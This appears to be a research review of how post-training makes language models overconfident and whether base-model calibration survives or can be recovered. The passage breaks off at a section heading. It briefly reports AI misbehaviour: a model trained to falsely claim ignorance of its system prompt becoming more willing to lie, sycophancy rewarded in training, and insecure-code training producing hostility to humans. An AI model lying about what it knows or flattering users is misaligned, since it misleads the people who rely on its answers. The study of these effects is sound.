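# Abstention and calibration as a test of how deep post-training changes go

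## The question, the rival answers and the measurements

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers train one to be a chatbot in two phases. During pre-training, the network learns to predict how books, web pages, forum threads and code continue, and the result is a base model. A base model given a question may answer it, or may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training is all the later training, which turns the base model into an assistant.

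Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the responses its developers want. Preference optimisation comes next and trains the model towards responses that people, or a stand-in for them, rate more highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, a separate reward model imitates human raters to score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on pairs of responses, one better than the other. Many recent models also undergo reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, and rewards only the right ones.

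*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if its prompt contains some sample dialogues; one early version used fourteen. So part of what post-training appears to create was already available before it began. The question here is how large that part is for one narrow kind of behaviour, namely how confident a model is and how readily it says "I don't know". Post-training changes both. It might overwrite what the base model was disposed to do when uncertain, connect existing mechanisms to new behaviour, or only hide the old disposition.

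The question has two versions, and answering yes to one does not settle the other. The first is whether a base model's well-calibrated uncertainty survives inside an assistant that sounds sure of everything. The second is whether, when developers have deliberately trained an assistant to say "I don't know", that habit is so shallow that the next round of training removes it.

### Abstention and its causes

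*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and traces it to three causes. The query may be unclear, as when someone asks who won the final without naming the sport, or it may be about something nobody could know. The model may lack the knowledge, so that any answer would probably be wrong. Or the request may conflict with human values, for instance by seeking help with a poison. The formal definition uses three scores from 0 to 1, for the answerability of the query, the model's confidence in its answer and the fit with human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. In between, it abstains partially, giving a disclaimer that it cannot answer and then a guess.

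The scheme groups under one name behaviours that may have little in common inside the network. A model can decline a harmful request (a safety refusal) without estimating whether it would answer correctly, but it needs that estimate to decline for lack of knowledge. In this report, "abstention" without a qualifier therefore means the kind that comes from missing knowledge or an unanswerable question, and findings about safety refusals apply to it only by analogy.

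To score abstention, researchers must first decide which questions to count as known to the model. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. Some benchmarks use one list of questions for every model, assuming that anything in Wikipedia is known and that the answers to questions about the future or unsolved problems are unknown. This takes little work, but it mislabels questions when a model was trained on a page and didn't retain its contents. The other method samples several answers to each question from the particular model and counts the question as known if enough of them are right. This locates the model's own knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot, though the line shifts with the chosen threshold and probably with further training.

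Li and colleagues also split honesty into self-knowledge (distinguishing what one knows from what one doesn't) and self-expression (faithfully putting what one knows into words). An overconfident assistant could be failing at either. If only self-expression has failed, the model still represents its uncertainty internally.

### Calibration, and why it takes two numbers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three signals of confidence: the probability the network assigns to the tokens of its answer, the figure it states in words when a prompt asks for one, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a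 claim that some training "ruined calibration" means little unless we know which signal the researchers measured.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts *N* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin *B<sub>m</sub>* between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

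A calibration error of zero is perfect. The figure depends on where the bins are drawn, and papers rarely justify their choice. A worse weakness is that a model can score zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, even though that confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers are right.

Discrimination therefore requires a second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it.

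A model can be badly overconfident and still rank its answers well. For example, it might answer 50 questions with 98.5 per cent confidence and get 40 right, then answer another 50 with 80 per cent confidence and get only 10 right. It is right half the time but never less than 80 per cent sure, yet the answers it is surer of are four times as likely to be right. Its confidences correspond to odds of about 64 to 1 and 4 to 1. Dividing both by 16 gives 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, or 80 and 20 per cent, which are the true rates. Dividing by a single number corrects the calibration only because the ranking was intact. Poor calibration and poor ranking both raise the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so a lower score is better.

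| The same 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as the model gives it | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Odds divided by 16 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 50 per cent for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Abstention requires the ranking. Under a rule such as "answer only above 75 per cent", this model would answer every question and get half of them wrong. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it would answer 50 questions and get 40 right. No threshold helps the model in the bottom row.

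### Why abstention makes a good test

Much of what post-training instils is hard to compare before and after. Nobody can say how polite a base model was, for example, because politeness has no answer key and a base model writes in whatever voice the prompt suggests. Confidence on factual questions is easier to compare because the answers can be checked. Confidence also comes in degrees, so an experimenter can distinguish a model whose confidences have all risen from one whose confidences no longer track whether its answers are correct. A yes-or-no behaviour would not show that difference. Finally, a base model's confidence can be measured from its token probabilities, without getting it to hold a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that these probabilities are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

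Token probability is the signal one can measure most cleanly in a base model, but users of an assistant see its wording. A gap between the two could come from the training or from the change of signal, so an experiment has to hold the signal fixed to tell which. Evidence from the largest developers is also limited. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some.

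### Suppression, repurposing, rewriting

Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of some country, gives one city a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, while the assistant made from it gives the first city 98 per cent. On the suppression account, the network still computes something like the old 60–40 split, and a later step sharpens it before the output. On the repurposing account, the network now uses the old split for some new behaviour. For example, the split could make an assistant that has learned to hedge more likely to say "I'm not certain". On the rewriting account, nothing in the network corresponds to the old split any longer.

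In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) list nearly the same possibilities for what happens to an unwanted capability after fine-tuning. The model might learn a minimal transformation on top of it, which they call a wrapper, it might lose the capability, or it might make more use of some other capability. They tested this on small transformers with artificial tasks. One model learned in pre-training to count the letter *a* in a string, with almost no training on *b*. It was then fine-tuned to count *b*s in strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*, and it appears to have done this by counting *a*s and adding one. When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to improve performance on the original task, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's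 internal activations) could still read off the number of *a*s. A higher learning rate did more damage to the old skill where it was of little real use for the new task.

The counting model also shows that suppression and repurposing can both be true of one model, because suppression is about what happened to the old behaviour and repurposing is about where the new behaviour came from. The model's count of *a*s is suppressed in the old task and repurposed for the new one. Rewriting contradicts suppression, and in its strong form it also contradicts repurposing.

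### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Since 2023, a broader debate about post-training has centred on the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malevolent requests that the model should fully or partly decline, yet it responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the bad intent was implicit.

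Critics replied that chat is the easy case. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that such tests reward mostly cosmetic changes of style and leave it unclear how models improve at reasoning. There was also the complaint that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to meet it with a definition from information theory. The complexity of a task *T* at performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

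$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program must contain, in compressed form, everything the adaptation needs, whether that is a prompt, training examples or new weights. The hypothesis then becomes that, given the pre-trained model, a short program is enough for many hard tasks. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised one base model of 32 billion parameters to 72.2 per cent on a set of school maths problems. The base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent unaided.

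By the same measure, post-training has a substantial effect but does not create new abilities. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed programs of megabytes, and in one case gigabytes, to reach their best scores with pre-trained models. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved scores little further. Part of this reduction may have occurred because the models' post-training data included the training sets for the same tasks. The estimates are also only upper bounds, since no one can prove that a shorter program does not exist.

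The original hypothesis bears on uncertainty only indirectly. It divides a model into knowledge and format, and confidence does not clearly belong to either, because how sure to sound is a matter of format, but whether the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones looks more like a capability. The hypothesis also concerns how little it takes to get the new behaviour, rather than how little it takes to get the old one back. But the definition also covers recovery if we let the task be "give calibrated confidences" and θ be the weights of the post-trained assistant. Suppression then looks right if the shortest program that succeeds is one number, as in the example of the 100 questions, but not if success takes thousands of labelled examples.

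### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's research blog, argue that post-training selects a character. To predict text well, a base model must model the people who write it and the people they write about, so pre-training yields a range of personas. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pre-training gives the network a distribution over possible Assistant characters, and each post-training example is evidence about which one is right. Characters who would have given the target response become more probable, and the others become less so. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt canshift it further. On this view, one can predict what the system will do by asking what the resulting Assistant would do.

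The theory has a consequence for abstention that the superficial alignment hypothesis lacks. Marks and colleagues consider training a model to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential. If the training response falsely claims not to know what the prompt contains, the theory implies that the Assistant becomes more like characters who are willing to lie. A response that openly declines to share the prompt does not carry this risk. By the same reasoning, teaching a model to say "I don't know" should be harmless only where it does not know, and researchers who train it to say this about questions it can answer may be making it more willing to lie.

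The theory fits repurposing best, since the Assistant draws on representations that pre-training built. It also allows for suppression, because the model can still produce other personas. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the line as though it were part of a data file, much as a base model would. But in another of their tests, post-training had changed predictions outside the Assistant's own turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's sentence about a coin toss that would decide between a task it favours and one it disfavours. It gave the favoured outcome a probability of 88 per cent and the other 1 per cent, while its base model typically stayed near 50–50 over many such variants. This should not happen if post-training only changes how the model behaves when it speaks as the Assistant.

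Marks and colleagues do not claim that the theory is complete. They accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, and they think it is poorly understood how much post-training only draws out abilities a model already has. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training adds little, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned to solve them from scratch.

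Both theories trace most assistant behaviour to pre-training, and neither fits well with the idea that post-training rewrites the model wholesale. They differ on how broadly a small change can affect behaviour. A change of persona may take very few examples and add little information to the model, yet still alter its behaviour in all areas, as when training on insecure code makes a model express hostility to humans.

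### What each account predicts

In principle, five kinds of experiment can distinguish the accounts. The "vectors" in the last row are directions in a network's activations, and "steering" means adding one to see whether behaviour changes.

| Test | Suppression | Repurposing | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter correction of confidence | Restores most of the base model's calibration, because the ranking survived | Works where stated confidence still draws on the old signal; may need a different number for each kind of question | Fails, because the ranking itself has decayed |
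| Transfer of trained abstention to new domains | Patchy; follows formats and topics that resemble the training data | Good wherever the base model's own uncertainty signal is good | As broad as the new training data, with no tie to the old signal |
| Changed prompt | A prompt unlike the training format brings the old behaviour back | Shifts how readily the model abstains, less so which questions it abstains on | Old behaviour does not return |
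| Short fine-tune | Old behaviour returns much faster than in a control that never had it | The link between signal and behaviour breaks or re-forms quickly; the signal stays | Old behaviour returns no faster than in the control |
| Probes or vectors from the base model | Probe still works; removing the mask restores the old output | Probe still works; steering along the old direction changes the new behaviour | Probe fails, though a new one may succeed |

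No single measurement settles much. A working probe supports suppression and repurposing equally, and only an intervention can distinguish them. A prompt that contains worked examples may teach the model the behaviour, so its success does not prove that the behaviour was already there but hidden. A successful one-parameter correction does not fully rule out rewriting, since the network could in principle have built a new signal that ranks answers just as well. Failures tend to be more informative. If no rescaling, prompt or probe recovers the old uncertainty, that is strong evidence against suppression.

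### What "deep" means, and why relearning needs a control

People who call a change shallow may be referring to behaviour (it affects few situations, or gives way to a new prompt), representation (the network encodes the same things as before), or weights (few parameters moved, or only those near the output). A change to a single model can be shallow in one sense but not in another. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had open models judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, before and after post-training. Probes from the base model mostly kept working on the text itself, which suggests the representation had changed little, but the answers got worse on average. Laubrock also joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another, and found that the weights responsible were in the early layers, far from the output. He concludes that the results partly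 support the superficial alignment hypothesis but also qualify it, which seems fair.

Safety research uses "shallow" in another sense. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) calls alignment shallow when training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the later ones close to the base model's. This definition is useful for long harmful instructions but less useful for abstention, because "I don't know" is only a few tokens long.

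*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) defines the durability of a suppression by how far the behaviour re-emerges when training continues. This is a sound measure of practical risk. Further training also looks like the most direct way to measure depth, but the behaviour's return is incomplete evidence that it had been there all along, because large models learn many things quickly, including things they never did before.

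Jain and colleagues dealt with this by adding a control. They pre-trained small models to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. They gave the same retraining to a control model whose pre-training had contained no twists. One method of fine-tuning cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 per cent, which was also the control's starting share. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44 or 56 per cent in the fine-tuned models, depending on the learning rate, and 31 per cent in the control. The original pre-training therefore still had an effect, but the control had more than doubled its share in the same 30 steps, and it caught up by step 3,000, at 81 per cent. Without the control, one would have credited all of the early recovery to a surviving capability.

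A control also has to match in everything except the behaviour at issue. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a model invented facts and compared them with facts whose names, possible answers and phrasing the model had met equally often, but never together. After training on other material had made the model partly forget, relearning a fact took about 18 per cent fewer updates than learning a never-seen one, a modest saving. The learned facts also started from a higher level, which Zhou had to adjust for. The advantage was far larger in chess. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that models which had never trained on a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models which had lost it and started from the same level. Even slight exposure matters, since models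 that had kept 3 per cent of the relevant examples needed a quarter of the training of models that had kept none.

That last figure is a problem for research on uncertainty. Researchers can easily make a fair control for taught abstention by taking the same model without the abstention training and giving both versions the same further training. They can hardly make one for the calibrated uncertainty of base models, because every base model has been trained on the task that produced that calibration, and on many texts in which people say they don't know.

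## How post-training makes models overconfident

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI tested the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the letters A, B, C and D. The report sorts these probabilities into bins and plots how often the options in each bin were right, so a calibrated model's results lie along the diagonal. The base model's results lay almost exactly on the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the results were clearly off the diagonal, and the ECE rose to 0.074.

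That is a tenfold increase, though from almost nothing. OpenAI showed only the start and end of post-training, so the graphs don't show which part of it caused the increase. They also don't include a measure of discrimination, so the finished model may have ranked its answers as well as it did before post-training. Later work has relied mostly on smaller open models, whose base versions anyone can download and test.

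### The same questions before and after

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with the assistants made from them on 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. It defined the confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The last two columns of the table count wrong answers given with at least 95 per cent confidence.

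| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
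| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

Part of the rise in ECE comes from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The assistants' accuracy was 8 to 11 percentage points lower, and a model that becomes less accurate without becoming less confident is overconfident by the difference. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the drop in accuracy would account for about 0.10 of the 0.24 increase in ECE.

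The assistants' token probabilities still ranked their answers fairly well. When the LLaMA-3.1 assistant was at least 95 per cent confident, it was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for its other answers. That cut-off alone gives an AUROC of 0.72. For the Qwen3-8B assistant, the figures were 74 and 22 per cent. Judging by token probabilities, then, post-training mainly inflated confidence.

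Another signal, semantic entropy, did collapse. It measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when the same question is asked several times. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.78 in base models and 0.51, almost exactly chance, in assistants. Huang and colleagues drew ten more samples for every confident error, and in 68 per cent of cases the assistant kept producing the same false answer, which semantic entropy cannot detect because the samples agree.

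The comparison has a confound, because the base models saw a prompt with a few worked examples while the assistants saw the question in chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in chat format, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that such models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply. Huang and colleagues therefore also gave three assistants the base model's prompt. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The assistants still made more confident errors than the base models, which made 63, 92 and 18 respectively.

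Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their conclusion that the changed weights explain most of the overconfidence. The plain prompt removed about half of the excess errors in Mistral, two-thirds in Qwen and 85 per cent in LLaMA. The errors that remained were still 4 to 14 times the base model's count, so the changed weights also contribute. Some of these counts differ from those in the larger comparison, so only the rough proportions are reliable.

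### From one stage to the next

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly, even the smallest, were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident.

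To see which stage was responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two did better. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result from a more controlled comparison, which applied three methods to Qwen3-4B-Instruct using identical data. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse. The DPO test was somewhat artificial, since for trivia and maths the "worse" response in each pair was an empty string. Calibration also worsened under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that GRPO left the model overconfident.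 GRPO raised accuracy more than SFT did, but SFT achieved much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data.

SFT can also contribute to overconfidence. In a LLaMA-3.1-8B family with a separate checkpoint for each stage, Huang and colleagues found that SFT narrowed the distribution over possible answers, and preference optimisation then widened the gap between the most likely answer and the rest. Longer preference training can make calibration worse. When they trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the data, its ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, while its accuracy fell from 47.6 to 42.9 per cent.

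### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied RLVR on its own by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems for about 120 steps. They call the starting model "base", but it had already been through post-training, so their results concern what RLVR adds to an existing assistant. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems.

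| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before RLVR | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after RLVR | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues say that calibration degraded, yet ECE fell on both signals because the model also solved more problems. They anticipate this objection and add a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But they define this measure as one part of the sum that makes up ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, and there must be a mistake if it is 0.362 when ECE is 0.248.

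The AUROC is more informative. It fell a little for token probabilities and ended up close to chance for stated confidence, which had ranked answers poorly to begin with. Training therefore not only inflated confidence but also made it worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the problem is worst in the stated confidence that users see. RLVR doesn't seem to always have this effect, though. In a separate experiment on programming problems, the AUROC rose on all three test sets, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

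### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

When a model reasons at length, researchers can measure its confidence at several points. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three new versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already an assistant, on the same mixture of maths problems. They trained one with SFT on a larger model's correct solutions, one with GRPO using a right-or-wrong reward, and one with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each token. Because they applied each method separately to the same starting model, the results don't show what happens when a developer applies the methods in sequence.

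Their measure of confidence depends on how peaked the distribution over the next token is. For the set *V<sub>k</sub>* of the *k* most probable tokens, with *k* = 20, it is

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in V_k} \log p(v)$$

If one token has nearly all the probability, the other 19 have tiny probabilities and *c* is large. Because *c* is not a probability, it can't be used to compute expected calibration error (ECE), so the study provides evidence only about discrimination.

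Li and colleagues checked whether a model's confidence at the first token, before any reasoning, predicted that it would solve the problem. The starting model had an average AUROC of 0.59. Distillation raised it to 0.64, SFT lowered it to 0.53, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.32. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to start out more confident on problems it later failed. On MATH500, the largest of the four test sets, the AUROC after reinforcement learning was 0.255. The model's confidence still carried information, because reversing the order would give 0.745, which is better than the starting model's 0.613. But a rule that abstains when initial confidence is low would disproportionately skip problems the model would have solved.

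The reinforcement-learning version did best after the reasoning. Li and colleagues drew 256 solutions to each problem and compared a plain majority vote with a vote among the most confident tenth. Restricting the vote raised the reinforcement-learning version's accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent. It barely changed the starting model's accuracy (46.2 to 46.4) and lowered that of the SFT version (59.8 to 54.4) and the distilled version (58.5 to 53.5). Towards the end, the distilled model became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones.

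SFT did better during the reasoning, where confidence was higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones by a fairly steady margin. On one set of competition problems, stopping low-confidence solutions partway raised the accuracy of the remaining ones from 18.8 to 26.9 per cent while using 30 per cent of the tokens.

The benefit of reinforcement learning after the reasoning seems to conflict with the lower AUROC that Ma and colleagues found after very similar training. But the two tests use different formulas for confidence and make different comparisons. A filtered vote depends on how well confidence ranks solutions to the same problem, whereas AUROC over a whole test set also compares answers to different problems. RLVR could improve the ranking within each problem but worsen it across problems.

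Some of the near-certainty after reasoning also predates RLVR. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* sampled 64 responses per question from models before RLVR and counted how often the final answer token had a probability above 0.99. It concludes that RLVR can't repair calibration, because it can only reinforce responses the model already produces, and those end in near-certain answers. Such answers would be expected if the reasoning has already named the answer, since the final token then repeats it.

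Models can also appear underconfident when their confidence is measured by sampling many solutions. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models that reasoned step by step through school maths problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100 per cent of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on harder competition problems.

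### Why rewards favour certainty

The training objective explains much of this. Suppose a model meets many questions that look alike to it, and the right answer is A in 60 per cent of them and B in the rest. Let *p* be the probability it gives to A. Pre-training and SFT minimise the average log loss *L*, while RLVR maximises the average reward *R*, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one:

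$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p), \qquad R(p) = 0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6, the true rate, but the average reward is highest at *p* = 1. Because the reward for each answer does not depend on how sure the model was, the model earns the most on average when it always gives the most likely answer. Answering "I don't know" would score zero, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks create the same incentive to guess.

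Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models are calibrated. If a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, shifting some probability away from its top answer whenever its confidence is 70 per cent would lower its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss, and they assume that pre-training already makes such simple improvements. The theory also requires the model to have some information, before it starts writing, about how likely it is to give each answer. This is plausible when the answer is a capital city, but not when it takes a long calculation.

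They tested this condition by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easy to predict this way were also better calibrated. The theory covers SFT, at least for questions that resemble the SFT data, because SFT uses the same loss. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but doesn't rule it out.

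For the other half, Ma and colleagues offer a proof that a right-or-wrong reward, without a term that encourages variety, leads the model to put all its probability on a single correct response. This claims too much, because any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward, even if they reason differently. The reward does push all the probability onto the right final answer to each training problem, which is enough for their purpose. To become overconfident, the model must also carry this near-certainty over to new problems where its answer is wrong. Ma and colleagues support that step with a general argument that a network's outputs change gradually with its inputs.

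DPO has a related property. Let Δ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The loss for the pair and its slope are

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β a positive constant. The slope is negative for every finite Δ, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, even for a pair of responses about something the model knows nothing about. Huang and colleagues regard this as the main source of confident errors. But the slope shrinks quickly as the gap grows, and a wider gap between two whole responses need not mean a larger lead for the model's favourite answer to another question. When they applied DPO to Qwen3-8B, they saw no runaway growth in that lead. In the extreme case, known as preference collapse, a model gives almost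 no probability to responses that only a minority of people prefer.

### What reward models prefer

These arguments concern token probabilities, not the confidence a model states in words. In RLVR, a program that checks the answer to a maths problem ignores a phrase such as "90 per cent sure" beneath it, so the training does not directly reward accurate statements of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence remains miscalibrated after such training. In RLHF, by contrast, the reward model scores the whole response, including any statement of confidence.

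Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects a reward model's ratings. They used a benchmark of nearly 3,000 pairs of responses, one better than the other. They made two copies of the same response and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, preferred the high-score copy in 97 per cent of cases when the response was the better one of its pair, and in 87 per cent when it was the worse one. When the worse response had a high score and the better one had a low score, ArmoRM chose the worse response 59 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when neither had a score. A model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, had a weaker form of the same bias, choosing the high-score copy of a response in about 60 per cent of comparisons.

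The bias exists, but its effect on the model trained against the reward is less clear. Leng and colleagues compared SFT models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, using six sets of questions and two styles of prompt. They report that calibration got worse, but their figures are mixed. After reinforcement learning, the ECE of stated confidence fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B and rose in 8 of the 12 for Mistral-7B.

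That may be because the training prompts in these runs didn't ask for a confidence score, so the bias towards high scores had little effect. In another run, 25 per cent of the single-turn prompts did ask for one. For Llama3-8B, the ECE was then higher than after the ordinary run in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the scores nearly stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On a test of everyday knowledge, for example, the AUROC was 0.589 after SFT, 0.582 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.511 when some training prompts asked for scores. For Mistral-7B, the ECE rose in only half of the comparisons. The AUROC had little room to fall, because the SFT models' stated confidence already distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.65.

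### Sycophantic training as a test

If rewarding a model for sounding certain harms its calibration, rewarding it for confident falsehoods should easily do the same. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B by rewarding sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Each training prompt contained a wrong answer. The model received 1 point for agreeing with it, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for language that expressed certainty. A control version received ordinary SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

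Calibration did not collapse in Sahoo's experiment, despite the paper's title. Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions after 750 steps of GRPO. The expected calibration error was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic version. The sycophantic version's differences from the other two could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.38 against the starting model and 0.41 against the control).

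The training may have been too weak. Before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo suspects that earlier instruction tuning had made it resistant. This also suggests that the experiment's "base" model was really an assistant, in which much of the usual damage to calibration may already have occurred. In addition, the bonus rewarded confident wording while the test measured letter probabilities, so the test would not have detected a change in the model's stated confidence.

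Even so, the experiment limits how large the effect on token probabilities can have been. A rise as big as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-4, also on MMLU questions, would have brought the ECE to about 0.16, which is above the sycophantic model's 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.082 to 0.135.

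## Whether lost calibration can be recovered

Post-training mostly raises confidence and does less harm to the ranking of answers. An adjustment that lowers confidence but keeps the ranking might therefore undo much of the damage. The usual one is temperature scaling. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, *z* for each option. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature τ:

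$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature τ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the options, and one below 1 concentrates it. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers choose the τ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers.

### What one number can repair

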